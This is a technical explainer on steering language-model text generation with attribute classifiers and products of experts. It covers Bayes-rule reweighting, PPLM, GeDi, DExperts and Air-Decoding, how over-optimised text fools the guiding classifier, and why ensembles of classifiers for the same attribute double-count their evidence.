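# Combining several attribute classifiers to steer text generation

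## How can a classifier steer a language model while it writes?

Controlled text generation means getting a language model to produce text with a chosen property, or attribute, such as a positive tone, a given topic or the absence of toxic language. Some methods leave the language model that writes the text, called the base model, unchanged and add a second model, a scorer, that rates text for the attribute. The scorer is often an ordinary classifier, like those that sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, and its ratings shift the choice of words as the text grows. A known weakness of using a single scorer is that text can get an excellent rating even if it is garbled or lacks the attribute. One remedy is to use several scorers, in the hope that one catches what another misses.

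The alternative is to train the attribute into the base model, by fine-tuning (further training on selected text) or reinforcement learning. *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides the field mainly into methods for the training stage and methods for the inference stage, when the model is already in use. Steering at the inference stage, also called decoding time, appeals mostly because it takes less compute. Fine-tuning a model with tens of billions of parameters takes substantial computing resources, as *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out, while most inference-time methods need no retraining and transfer from one model to another.

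A less obvious reason is that fine-tuning on formal text also teaches a model whatever else sets that text apart from its original training data. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, found that a model they had fine-tuned on film reviews tended to turn any prompt into a film review. When they used the same model only as a scorer to guide the larger GPT-2, they got positive or negative text on a wide range of subjects.

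### Bayes' rule, one word at a time

A language model writes by repeated prediction. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one). A sampling procedure picks a token, the token joins the text, and the model predicts again. The probability of a whole text x is the product of these steps:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

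Steering means sampling from p(x | a) instead, the distribution of texts that have attribute a. Bayes' rule connects the two:

p(x | a) ∝ p(x) · p(a | x)

The sign ∝ stands for "proportional to": one multiplies, then divides every result by the total so that the probabilities again add up to 1. The base model supplies p(x). The other factor, p(a | x), is the probability that text x has the attribute, which is just what a classifier estimates. Most implementations put an exponent λ on it, the guidance strength:

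p(x) · p(a | x)^λ

At λ = 0 the classifier drops out and the base model is back unchanged. At λ = 1 the formula is Bayes' rule.

Suppose the text so far is "The film was", the attribute is positive sentiment, and only three words can follow.

| Next word | Base model | Classifier (positive) | Result at strength 1 | Result at strength 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| terrible | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
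| fine | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| superb | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.61 |

At strength 1, the products are 0.025, 0.24 and 0.095. Dividing each by their sum, 0.36, gives the fourth column. At strength 4, the classifier's figures are first raised to the fourth power, so 0.05 becomes nearly 0, 0.60 becomes about 0.13 and 0.95 becomes about 0.81.

"Terrible" is not the most likely word in either case, so the choice is between "fine" and "superb". The base model gives "fine" four times the probability of "superb". The classifier scores "superb" at 0.95 and "fine" at 0.60, a ratio of about 1.58, so each unit of strength λ multiplies the odds of "superb" over "fine" by 1.58. Just past λ = 3, "superb" becomes more likely than "fine". The base model's preference counts only once however high λ goes, so raising λ keeps moving probability towards words that the base model finds unlikely, provided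 the classifier rates them even slightly higher. If the 0.95 is a mistake, raising λ amplifies that mistake too.

When the strength is above 1, the formula is no longer Bayes' rule. An exponent of 4 has the same effect as multiplying in four identical classifiers and treating their evidence as independent. Yang and Klein (2021) leave the strength at 1 in *FUDGE* because any other value departs from their Bayesian derivation. Krause and colleagues use 30, which would give "superb" a probability of more than 99.99 percent in the example above. That figure somewhat overstates the effect of a single word in their method, because their classifier averages its evidence over the length of the text.

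The exponent does have a principled reading, and it needs a measure of how far steering has moved the base model. The usual one is the KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler). For a steered distribution q and a base distribution p it is

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) · ln( q(x) / p(x) )

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as q puts weight where p has little. In the three-word example it is about 0.46 at strength 1 and about 1.09 at strength 4. *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) gives the distribution that maximises average reward minus β times the divergence from the base model. It is the base probability times exp(reward/β), normalised. If the reward is the logarithm of the classifier's probability, the second factor becomes p(a | x) to the power 1/β. Guidance strength is then 1/β, so the penalty per unit of divergence at strength 4 is a quarter of the penalty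 at strength 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) had drawn the same connection for training, with the base model as the prior. The same trade-off between score and closeness to the base model therefore arises in reinforcement learning.

A fixed strength is a compromise because the text does not always leave a choice of next word. After "in spite", for example, the next word is "of", whatever the sentiment. *ECO Decoding* (Shin, Kim and Ko, 2025) therefore recomputes the exponents at every step, giving more weight to whichever distribution, the base model's or the classifier's, is more concentrated on a few words. With a small dialogue model and the FUDGE classifier, this raised accuracy on the target emotion from 77 to 81 percent and left a grammar score unchanged. With the larger Llama 2 and a different steering method, the gain was only 0.2 points.

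The formula applies to a whole text, but the classifier has to steer the model before the text is complete. The correct factor is therefore the probability that the finished text will have the attribute, averaged over every way the text might continue. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) explains that this average cannot be computed exactly when the classifier is a neural network, because that would require generating every continuation. Yang and Klein approximate it by cutting each training text off at every possible point and training the classifier to predict the complete text's label from each fragment. With this predictor, the system can plan ahead a little. In one of their poems, a line of ten syllables had to rhyme with "fear". After seven syllables the system could already have written "clear", but it wrote "pretty" first, which made "clear" the tenth syllable.

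Researchers disagree about whether this special training is necessary. *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* (2025), which uses FUDGE to control the difficulty of conversation, argues that off-the-shelf classifiers can't predict a future attribute because the task is too different from ordinary classification. *Classifiers are Better Experts for Controllable Text Generation* (2022) uses arbitrary existing classifiers and reports better perplexity and accuracy than several rival methods. The answer may depend on the attribute. An ordinary classifier will rate a fragment as if it were complete, which is probably good enough for sentiment or toxicity, since these often show early, but would be useless for a rhyme at the end of a line.

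### Three places where a score can enter

Reweighting the next token, as in the worked example, is one way for a classifier to steer a language model. It needs only the base model's output probabilities, but the classifier has to rate every candidate token at every step, and vocabularies can exceed 20,000 tokens. Yang and Klein rate only the 200 candidates that the base model finds most likely. Krause and colleagues get all the ratings from two passes through a small language model, one conditioned on the attribute and one on its opposite. They measured 0.060 seconds per token for a large version of GPT-2 alone and 0.095 with this guidance.

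Another method changes the hidden states, the internal vectors from which a language model computes its probabilities. *Plug and Play Language Models* (PPLM; Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) computes the gradient of the classifier's score, the direction in which a small change to these vectors would raise the score most. Before each token, PPLM takes three to ten small steps in that direction, with additional terms to keep the text fluent. The classifier can have only about a thousand parameters per attribute, compared with 345 million in the base model, but the repeated passes make generation slow. Krause and colleagues measured 3.1 seconds per token.

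Reranking applies the classifier after the text is complete. The base model writes n texts, the classifier rates each one, and the highest-rated one is kept. This avoids the problem of rating unfinished text, but the classifier can only select the wanted text if it is among the n samples.

Dathathri and colleagues tried all three with GPT-2 and asked human judges how often the text matched its target. The reweighting row comes from a separate round of judging, in which PPLM with reranking scored somewhat lower (47.8 and 61.1) than it does here.

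| Where the score enters | On topic (%) | Right sentiment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 11.1 | 19.3 |
| Reranking | 15.8 | 41.5 |
| Gradients on hidden states | 46.9 | 39.6 |
| Gradients, then reranking | 51.7 | 73.7 |
| Reweighting of next tokens | 35.7 | 18.9 |

Reranking helped little with topics but a good deal with sentiment. This fits its limitation, since a base model produces negative sentences fairly often by chance but passages about space much less often. Later work has not confirmed the poor results for reweighting. Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, ran twelve systems on the same prompts and averaged the results of three sentiment classifiers. GeDi, which reweights, reached 91 percent, and PPLM reached 74 percent. DExperts, which also reweights, using one language model trained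 on wanted text and one on unwanted text, reached only 50 percent. That is no better than chance, and may be due as much to the settings as to the method. The gap of about 40 points between the two reweighting systems suggests that the quality of the scorer matters at least as much as where it is applied.

A system can use more than one of the three approaches. A pipeline in *Generating Reading Comprehension Exercises with Large Language Models for Educational Applications* (2025) adjusts token probabilities to produce three candidate texts, then uses GeDi's toxicity classifier to choose among them.

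### Two meanings of "ensemble"

People who write about an ensemble of classifiers in this setting can mean two quite different things.

In a multi-attribute combination, each scorer rates a different attribute, such as sentiment, topic or fluency, to test whether a single text can meet several requirements at once. For example, Yang and Klein's poetry system used one predictor for metre, one for rhyme and one for the end of the sentence. It added their log-probabilities, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities (a product of experts). The system completed 44 percent of couplets correctly, while the base model alone completed none correctly.

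In a same-attribute ensemble, all the scorers rate the same attribute, as when three sentiment classifiers trained on different data each judge whether a review is positive. The question for such an ensemble is whether the scorers can correct one another's mistakes.

The difference matters for the failure described at the outset. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives top marks to "superb superb superb". A topic classifier would not necessarily give that text a low score. A second sentiment classifier might, if it has not learned the same error. A fluency scorer very likely would, but it would not help when the sentiment classifier misclassifies a fluent, bitterly sarcastic sentence as praise. The difference also affects whether the scores should be multiplied. Shin and colleagues multiply the scores for several attributes, assuming that the attributes are conditionally independent, which is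 at least arguable for emotion and type of utterance. Two classifiers that rate the same text for the same attribute are plainly not independent, so multiplying their scores counts much of the evidence twice.

Success also has to be measured differently for several attributes than for one. Earlier work typically averaged the success rates for each attribute. Lorandi and Belz count a text only if every attribute is right, which gives much lower figures. A system called Prior CTG got the sentiment right in 85.5 percent of texts and the topic in 64.9 percent, an average of 75.2, but it got both right in only 53.9 percent. Multi CTG got both right in 12.5 percent, the rate expected from random guessing with two sentiments and four topics, though its average of 37.5 percent could suggest partial control.

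### Fluency and held-out scorers

In most experiments, researchers report a text's perplexity to show whether steering has damaged it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token under a language model. If the model assigned every token a probability of 0.1, the perplexity would be 10; at 0.4 it would be 2.5. Lower values mean more predictable text, and researchers use predictability as a rough proxy for fluency. They often compute perplexity with a different model from the one that wrote the text, as Dathathri and colleagues did.

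Perplexity is a crude proxy for fluency, because good writing can have high perplexity and repetitive text can have low perplexity, since it is very predictable. In Yang and Klein's test, Shakespeare's own couplet endings had a perplexity of 334, compared with 44 for those of the plain base model. In Lorandi and Belz's topic comparison, CTRL, a model trained from scratch to follow control codes, had the lowest perplexity of any system, but only 8.5 percent of its three-word sequences were distinct, compared with 89 percent for GeDi.

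When measuring whether steered text has the desired attribute, one needs to distinguish the classifier that guided generation from a held-out classifier that scores only the finished text. High scores from the guiding classifier are expected because the procedure searched for text that would get them, so *Mix and Match* (2022) reports accuracy on both kinds. In *SSD-LM* (2022), for example, the accuracy of the steered text was 99.0 percent according to a guiding classifier trained on Twitter posts and 94.1 percent according to a held-out classifier trained on Yelp reviews. Some of that gap may be disagreement that two classifiers would show on any text, so a gap alone does not prove that the text fooled the guiding classifier.

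A small gap does not prove the opposite either. For one set of tests, Krause and colleagues trained the generator on half of their data and the checking classifier on the other half, because two models trained on the same examples could learn the same spurious correlations, which would inflate the measured success. Held-out classifiers also disagree with each other. When Lorandi and Belz had three sentiment classifiers rate the same GeDi texts, the success rates were 95.0, 97.6 and 81.0 percent.

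Using human judges can change the measured rate even more. In the sentiment experiment by Dathathri and colleagues, a held-out classifier classified 52 percent of the unsteered texts as having the target sentiment, while people found it in 19 percent. This is probably partly because the judges could answer "neither".

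## Why does text guided by one classifier often fool that classifier?

A sentiment classifier's 95 percent accuracy on unseen film reviews does not show how well it will classify strings that no reviewer would write. It still gives such strings a score between 0 and 1, often an extreme one, because no examples in the training data trained it to score them near the middle.

For example, a toy classifier might start from a total of −0.5, add 1.5 for each "superb" in the text, and convert the total t into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−t)). One "superb" gives 0.73, three give 0.98 and six give more than 0.999. The rule would do reasonably well on real reviews, since few people use the word more than once or twice and those who do are usually pleased. But "superb" six times in a row gets a higher score than almost any sensible review.

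This flaw is harmless as long as the classifier only sorts reviews written by people. It becomes a problem in steering because the procedure searches for high-scoring text and has no separate test of whether that text is actually positive. At low guidance strength, the easiest way to raise the score is usually to write something positive. Once the text is plainly positive, the score can still rise, but mostly through features that merely accompanied praise in the training data, such as piled-up adjectives. With even stronger guidance, the text stops resembling the training data at all, and the classifier's score becomes an untested extrapolation. Raising the score after the text has stopped improving is called over-optimisation.

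Guided text can fool a classifier even when the classifier's mistakes are rare. Suppose that one text in a thousand is nonsense that the classifier wrongly rates at 0.999, while good positive texts get 0.95. Someone who reads texts at random will rarely see the nonsense, but a procedure that keeps the highest-rated of ten thousand texts will almost always return it. A low average error rate therefore doesn't prevent the problem. The error rate among the highest-scoring texts matters more, and ordinary test sets contain few such texts.

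### PPLM's gradient steps and the brakes on them

Dathathri and colleagues described this danger in 2019, when they introduced PPLM, the method that steers by changing a language model's hidden states. A transformer, the type of network behind GPT-2, stores a set of vectors for every token it has processed, and earlier text influences the next word only through this store. If H is the store, PPLM adds a correction ΔH to it. The correction starts at zero before each new token and grows by repeated steps:

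ΔH ← ΔH + α · g / ‖g‖^γ, where g = ∇ log p(a | H + ΔH)

Here g is the gradient of the classifier's log-probability for attribute a, ‖g‖ is its length and α is the step size. For sentiment, Dathathri and colleagues set α to 0.03 and γ to 1 and took ten steps per token. With γ at 1, dividing by ‖g‖ makes every step the same length within each layer, so the correction keeps growing at the same rate even when the classifier's score is close to its maximum.

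"Plug and Play Language Models" warns that, without some restraint, repeated steps to raise a classifier's score soon lead to "unrealistic adversarial or fooling examples", as the language model assigns the text lower and lower probability. These terms come from image recognition. Jason Yosinski, who co-wrote the paper, had also co-written a 2015 paper on unrecognisable images that neural networks classify with high confidence.

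PPLM has two remedies, and both use the unmodified base model as an anchor. One adds a penalty to the objective for the KL divergence between the modified and unmodified next-token distributions, with a weight of 0.01. The other, called fusion, mixes the two distributions just before sampling:

p_final ∝ p_modified^γ′ · p_base^(1−γ′)

The exponent γ′ lies between 0.8 and 0.95. A value of 1 would remove the base model's influence on this step, and 0 would remove the steering. With γ′ this close to 1, fusion restrains the steering only mildly. Suppose steering has raised a word's probability to 0.6, which is 600 times the base model's 0.001. With γ′ at 0.9, the word still keeps about half its weight (0.32 before normalising).

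Samples generated with different step sizes show how the safeguards against degenerate text can fail. The scorer here is a list of science words rather than a trained classifier, and the score is the logarithm of the total probability that the language model gives to the listed words. Starting from "The potato", a step size of 0.01 produced a passable article about nutrition. At 0.04, the text said the potato had "a structure called an electron spin resonance". At 0.05, the second sentence began repeating the word "experiment", and at 0.1 the repetition began after seven words. "Experiment" is on the list, so this text gets close to the best possible score. The researchers wanted a listed word to appear at least once, but the score rewards one at every position. They held the other settings fixed, so the KL penalty and fusion were presumably active throughout. In a similar case, stopping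 the updates after 20 tokens removed most of the repetition.

The ablation, an experiment that switches parts of a method on and off, compares the plain base model, reranking, gradient steps, and gradient steps with reranking. The previous section gave their success rates. Human judges also rated fluency on a scale from 1 to 5, and these ratings show how much fluency was lost in achieving that success.

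| Variant | Fluency, topic task | Fluency, sentiment task | Perplexity, sentiment task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.60 | 3.54 | 42.1 |
| Reranking | 3.68 | 3.65 | 44.6 |
| Gradient steps | 3.39 | 2.79 | 41.8 |
| Gradient steps, then reranking | 3.52 | 3.29 | 46.6 |

On sentiment, reranking and gradient steps hit the target about equally often. Reranking did not reduce fluency, but gradient steps lowered the fluency rating by three quarters of a point. This is expected if the problem comes from moving away from familiar text, since reranking can only choose among texts that the base model wrote by itself. Perplexity did not reflect the drop in fluency at all. The ablation does not measure how much the two remedies help, because no variant with gradient steps switches them off.

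Ajwani, Zhu and colleagues (2024) come closer to such a test in *Plug and Play with Prompts*. They put a "soft prompt", a short sequence of trainable vectors, in front of the text and tune it by gradient descent until a discriminator assigns the wanted style to GPT-2's output. They report that the prompts soon produce text that fools the discriminator but is less coherent. To counter this, they add a fluency penalty that grows as the prompt shifts the model's word probabilities further from what they would be without it. They then use a separate classifier to measure the style. The labels in their results table suggest the following comparison for the two sentiment datasets.

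| | Right style, SST-5 (%) | Perplexity, SST-5 | Right style, Yelp (%) | Perplexity, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 29 | 12 | 40 | 12 |
| Tuned prompt, no penalty | 35 | 60 | 42 | 82 |
| Tuned prompt with penalty | 61 | 25 | 57 | 21 |

The fluency penalty improved both fluency and control over style, although one might expect it to weaken control. The improvement in control makes sense if the text generated without the penalty scored well on the discriminator but didn't convey the sentiment. However, the table omits the guiding discriminator's own scores, so we can't tell how much the text fooled it.

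### A search that left its training data behind

Finding out where such a search ends up requires measuring distances. Bing and Shao (2026) did this in *The Illusion of Control* for a system that steers through a numerical code. Their language models write restaurant reviews with four chosen attributes: sentiment, the reviewer's gender, type of cuisine and grammatical tense. In training, an encoder condenses a real review into 128 numbers, 32 for each attribute. For each attribute, a small classifier called a head learns to recover the attribute from its block of 32 numbers. Another component, the injector, feeds the code into the language model's layers, and the model learns to reproduce the review.

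When someone wants a new review, there is no existing text to encode. The obvious way to get a code is to search for one to which the heads assign the wanted labels. Bing and Shao call this classifier inversion and take 50 gradient steps for each attribute.

The search succeeded according to the heads, but it failed on every model Bing and Shao tried according to separate classifiers that read the generated reviews. Average accuracy across the four attributes was 41.5 percent with a Llama model of 1 billion parameters, 43.0 and 46.9 percent with two sizes of GPT-2, and 45.3 percent with a Qwen model. Random guessing gives an average of 42.5 percent, because three attributes have two possible values and the fourth, cuisine, has five. One request for a negative review of a bar produced "class class class Class Class Class Kids". Bing and Shao had the language model Claude rate 20 of these texts,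 and it rated none as a fluent review. Nine were incoherent strings of words, and the other eleven were mostly grammatical but about something else, such as city news. Accuracy stayed within five points of chance even when the search ran for up to 1,000 steps.

The researchers encoded 4,000 training reviews and measured how far other codes lay from the centre of these encodings, in units of their spread. The code of a real review lay at about 1.0, while codes from classifier inversion lay at 3.3 to 3.7. A small network that maps the requested labels directly to a typical code gave codes at 0.5 to 0.6, and these produced good reviews. The inverted codes were thus three to seven times as far from the centre as codes that worked. An inverted code made the injector disturb the Llama model's hidden states about 40 times as strongly as the code of a real review did, and those of the smaller GPT-2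 about 2.7 times as strongly.

Measuring distance from the training codes can show only a correlation, so Bing and Shao repeated the search with a penalty on that distance. Accuracy rose to 57.4 percent for the smaller GPT-2 and 52.8 percent for Llama, and perplexity fell from about 130 to about 20. This penalty might have helped only by pulling every code towards the average, since an average code yields an average, readable review. Their other penalty makes that explanation less likely. It is zero within two standard deviations of the centre, so it doesn't pull codes in that range towards the average, and it still raised accuracy by 8.5 and 9.0 points.

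Staying near the training data was not enough, though. Even the best penalised search remained 7 to 29 points behind the small network that maps labels to codes, and heavier penalties reduced accuracy again. A likely reason is that a head only separates one label from another and contains little information about where a label's typical codes lie, which is what the small network learns.

The collapse in this experiment is worse than what a method like GeDi would face in ordinary steering. The experiment optimises a code instead of choosing tokens, and its search objective leaves out the base model's word probabilities, which constrain the text at every step of token-level decoding. Accuracy at chance level is also weak evidence by itself, since Bing and Shao quote earlier results on the same benchmark in which PPLM and FUDGE, which both use the base model's probabilities, scored 42.5 and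 41.7 percent. The distance measurements and the effect of the penalties are stronger evidence.

The system had four scoring heads, one per attribute, but they offered no protection against this failure. Each head took only its own block of 32 numbers as input, so changing the sentiment block could not alter the cuisine head's output. Bing and Shao tried a training term to keep the heads from interfering with one another, but dropped it because its value was always exactly zero. Because each head scored a different attribute, the experiment leaves open whether an ensemble of several heads for the same attribute would have detected the failure.

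Some of the outside classifiers also misjudged the damaged text. In a simpler test with sentiment as the only attribute, one held-out classifier put the success rate of classifier inversion at 50 percent, which is chance. Another put it at 92 percent because it tends to label broken text as positive. The text had a perplexity of 432, against 17 for text generated from the codes of real reviews. If the second classifier had been the only check, the method would have looked successful. If two members of an ensemble shared a similar tendency, averaging their scores would not remove the error.

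### When the classifier is right and the text still falls apart

Steered text can become unreadable even when the classifier makes no mistake. In *Air-Decoding*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe "attribute collapse", a rapid loss of fluency once guidance strength passes a critical value. They trace it to the difference in weight between words that express the attribute and words that only hold a sentence together.

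In their example, the text so far is "The painting" and the target is positive sentiment. Like GeDi, their system derives its classifier from two language models, one for positive and one for negative text. The positive model assigns a probability of 0.10 to "good" and 0.03 to "of". The negative model assigns them 0.01 and 0.05. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the text is positive is 0.10/0.11 = 0.909 if the next word is "good", and 0.03/0.08 = 0.375 if it is "of".

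These numbers are correct, since "good" is better evidence of praise than "of", but "The painting good" is ungrammatical. At strength 1, the classifier favours "good" by a factor of 2.4, which the base model's preference for grammatical text can easily outweigh, but at strength 10 the factor is nearly 7,000.

Air-Decoding narrows the gap by replacing each probability p from the two language models with −1/ln p. The ranking of the words stays the same, but the classifier's values become 0.667 for "good" and 0.46 for "of", so the factor at strength 10 drops to about 41. Zhong and colleagues compared Air-Decoding with other methods on the same base model, GPT-2 medium, and measured sentiment with a separately trained classifier.

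| Method | Right sentiment (%) | Perplexity | Human fluency (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeDi | 94.2 | 169.9 | 2.60 |
| DExperts | 94.7 | 52.0 | 3.02 |
| PPLM | 69.1 | 34.9 | 3.56 |
| Air-Decoding | 96.8 | 26.7 | 3.96 |

GeDi's row has the typical pattern of attribute collapse. A classifier that took no part in the steering finds the sentiment in 94 percent of the texts, yet people rate their fluency poorly. In the cases of fooling above, the wanted attribute was largely missing too. (DExperts does far better here than the 50 percent it reached in Lorandi and Belz's comparison, which strengthens the suspicion that its settings were to blame there.)

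The example does not fully explain why the compression works. Zhong and colleagues use a strength of 140, at which even the reduced factor of 1.45 would favour "good" over "of" by more than 10²² to 1 at that first step. They report that, at high strength, about 10 percent of the 200 likeliest output words are also among the top 200 for both the base model and the attribute classifier, compared with 1 percent without the compression. This makes more words available that suit both, but they leave the underlying reason to future research.

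Gu, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Controllable Text Generation with Position-Aware Weighted Decoding*, attribute the problem to positions in the sentence rather than to words. In their example, a model steered to write about the military from the prompt "The potato" reaches the phrase "one of the world's first". The base model's top candidates for the next word include "vegetables" and "crops". PPLM at high strength ranks "war" first, and a sentence later the text has degenerated into "it was war war for war".

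A regulator multiplies the guidance strength at each position by a factor. The simpler version calculates this factor by adding up the base model's probabilities for a list of words related to the attribute, then dividing by a threshold. For a military topic, the factor is small and steering fades out when the base model gives military words little probability. When those words are plausible, the factor can exceed 1 and strengthen the steering. In the same potato example, the text generated with the regulator called the potato one of the world's "first major crops" and mentioned the British navy a sentence later, where it fitted.

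To measure the trade-off, Gu and colleagues fitted a line to perplexity against the measured probability of positive sentiment. Raising that probability by 0.1 increased PPLM's perplexity by about 14 points without the simpler regulator and 6 with it. For FUDGE the increase fell from 7 points to 2, and for GeDi and DExperts it fell by more than half. This sentiment test used only two openings, "My dog died" and "The food is awful", so the exact figures warrant some caution. The word list is also flawed, because it counts "tank", "company" and "win" as military words.

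A second sentiment classifier would do little against either problem. It would also correctly rate "good" above "of", so the average of the two scores would still favor "good". The penalty for "The painting good" has to come from the base model or from a scorer that rates fluency.

### Scoring a sentence before it ends

The classifier can also go wrong because it has to score an unfinished sentence. Gu and colleagues note that steering methods use this score as an approximation to the score of the whole text. "The film never" looks like the start of a complaint, so a method steering towards praise will tend to avoid it, although "The film never drags" is a compliment.

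PPLM makes the approximation rougher still. Dathathri and colleagues train their sentiment classifier on complete sentences, then use it to improve only the next token. Picking a token would interrupt the gradient, so they give the classifier a probability-weighted average of all candidate tokens, which they acknowledge is a biased estimate. The classifier therefore rates an incomplete sentence that ends in a blend of tokens, which never occurs in real text.

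Fragments are unfamiliar input, so this failure partly resembles the fooling described earlier. But it can occur without any search, because an unfinished sentence can mislead the classifier at the first step and at a low guidance strength. The remedies also differ. Training on truncated texts, as FUDGE does, makes fragments familiar, and reranking avoids them by scoring only complete texts. Adding another classifier trained on complete reviews would probably not help, since both would be likely to misread "The film never". Gu and colleagues mention the approximation but don't measure its effect, so it is unknown how much of the damage in steered text it causes.

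## What happens when several language models' probabilities are multiplied?

The factor that steers a base model can come from one or more other language models instead of a classifier. This is called a product of experts. Hinton (2000), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, describes multiplying the probabilities that several models assign to the same data and then renormalising.

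p(x) = p₁(x) · p₂(x) · … · p_k(x) / Z

Z is the sum of the numerator over every possible x.

When models' probabilities are multiplied, one low probability is enough to rule out a word. A mixture, the more familiar way to combine models, averages the probabilities instead. Suppose one model gives a word a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.001. The mixture gives it about 0.25, so the word remains a strong candidate. The product is 0.0005 before renormalising, 20 times lower than for a word to which both models give 0.1. Hinton argues for the product because each expert can concentrate on a single constraint while the others rule out data that break theirs. In a 2001 talk with the same title, Hinton gave an example of combining attributes in language, in which one expert makes the tenses in a string of words agree and another makes the number agree.

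Steering methods differ from Hinton's scheme, which trains the experts together so that their product fits the data. Steering methods usually multiply separately trained models, so nothing in the training prevents two experts from learning the same thing.

The other departure is that steering methods renormalise at every token, over the vocabulary only. This avoids the difficulty of sampling from a product, which Hinton notes in the 2002 journal version of the paper, and of computing Z, which for text would be a sum over all possible texts. But it gives a different distribution. Suppose two models both give A and B an even chance of being the first word. After A, one model gives the two possible next words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. After B, both models give 0.9 and 0.1. If we multiply the probabilities of complete two-word texts and then renormalise,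 texts beginning with B get 82 percent of the probability, because the models agree about what follows B. If we multiply and renormalise word by word, they get only 50 percent, and the rest goes to texts beginning with A, where the models disagree about the next word.

### An expert and an anti-expert

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, combine three language models: the base model, an expert trained on text with the wanted attribute, and an anti-expert trained on text with the unwanted one. Each model outputs a number called a logit for every token, and the softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising them. With z, z⁺ and z⁻ for the logits of the base model, expert and anti-expert, the rule is

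p_new = softmax( z + α · (z⁺ − z⁻) )

Adding logits multiplies probabilities, so this is the same as

p_new ∝ p · (p⁺ / p⁻)^α

Here α is the guidance strength. In the earlier example with "The film was", an expert on positive text and an anti-expert on negative text can replace the classifier.

| Next word | Base model | Expert | Anti-expert | Ratio | Result at α = 1 | Result at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
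| terrible | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.005 |
| fine | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.67 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| superb | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4.00 | 0.35 | 0.59 |

At α = 1, multiplying the base probabilities by the ratios gives 0.083, 0.667 and 0.400, and dividing each by their sum, 1.15, gives the final probabilities. At α = 2, the ratios are squared before multiplying. "Superb" overtakes "fine" at about α = 1.6, even though the expert gives "fine" the highest probability. Stronger guidance moves probability towards the words on which the expert and anti-expert differ most, rather than bringing the text closer to what the expert would write.

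The division is useful because it cancels what the two models have in common. Liu and colleagues trained their non-toxic expert on online comments from the same source as the toxic comments. Both models therefore learned the style of online comments, and the division removes most of that style.

Unfortunately, the ratio can also be high when both models give a word a very low probability. Suppose the text already reads "superb superb", and the expert gives a third "superb" a probability of 0.001 while the anti-expert gives it 0.00001. The ratio is 100. In a plain product, the expert's low probability would lower the word's score, but in the DExperts rule only a low probability from the base model can offset the high ratio.

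Liu and colleagues strengthen the base model's ability to rule out tokens by truncating its distribution before combining the models. They keep the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability under the base model reaches 90 percent. The experts can only reweight tokens in this set, so a token outside it is never chosen, however large its ratio. Within the set, a high α can still outweigh the base model's probabilities.

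### GeDi's route through Bayes' rule

GeDi also compares a wanted with an unwanted distribution, but it gets both from one class-conditional language model, which has learned to write differently depending on a label at the start of the text. Bayes' rule then gives a classifier, as in the earlier example with "The painting". If the two labels a and ā are equally common,

p(a | x) = p(x | a) / ( p(x | a) + p(x | ā) ) = r / (1 + r), where r = p(x | a) / p(x | ā)

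GeDi and DExperts start from the same kind of ratio, r, but GeDi converts it to a score between 0 and 1 using r / (1 + r). In the example, ratios of 0.17, 1.67 and 4 become 0.14, 0.63 and 0.80. A word with a ratio of 100 would score 0.99, only 1.24 times the score of "superb". In DExperts at α = 1, its factor would be 25 times that of "superb". For very small ratios, r / (1 + r) is nearly equal to r, so both methods penalise unwanted words about equally. The conversion mainly limits the reward for words that strongly express the attribute, although the strength of 30 that Krause and colleagues use undoes much of that limit.

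GeDi's ratio covers the whole text so far, whereas the DExperts ratio covers only the next token. Once a text is clearly positive, GeDi's score is high for most candidate tokens and differs less between them, so the steering weakens. In practice, GeDi averages the evidence over the length of the text, which reduces this effect. DExperts applies the same α at every token.

Krause and colleagues use the word "cinematic" to show how style cancels out. A class-conditional model trained on film reviews gives this word a high probability under either label, so the word is weak evidence of sentiment and r stays near 1. This is why a model that keeps writing film reviews when used alone can guide GPT-2 on other subjects.

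They also train the class-conditional model partly as a classifier. The training loss is

λ · L_g + (1 − λ) · L_d

where L_g is the ordinary language-modelling loss, L_d is the classification loss and λ is a weight. (It has nothing to do with guidance strength.) At λ = 1 the model learns only to predict text. Krause and colleagues set λ to 0.6 in their sentiment experiments and report that including the classification loss made the model a better classifier but a worse predictor of text. GeDi's scorer is therefore something between an expert language model and an ordinary classifier.

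### Multiplying in a copy of the same expert

Liu and colleagues note in a footnote that DExperts can easily be extended to several experts and anti-experts by adding or subtracting their logits, but they did not test this. The version they tested uses three language models but only one contrast, between an expert and an anti-expert, so those two models form a single scorer rather than an ensemble of scorers for the same attribute.

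Suppose someone adds a second expert and anti-expert that happen to be exact copies of the first pair:

p · (p⁺ / p⁻)^α · (p⁺ / p⁻)^α = p · (p⁺ / p⁻)^(2α)

As with identical classifiers, the copies only raise the guidance strength. In the table above, adding them at α = 1 would raise the probability of "superb" from 0.35 to 0.59, though they add no new evidence about the word.

Multiplying probabilities would be right if the scorers' evidence were independent. Suppose positive and negative texts are equally common, and two classifiers each give a text a 0.8 probability of being positive, which is odds of 4 to 1. If their evidence is independent once we know the text's true label, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds to 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. If the second classifier is a copy of the first, the correct probability is still 0.8. Real classifiers for the same attribute fall between these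 cases and are often trained on much the same data.

To see what this does to mistakes, take the logarithm of each scorer's preference for one word over another and split it into three parts:

sᵢ = v + e + uᵢ

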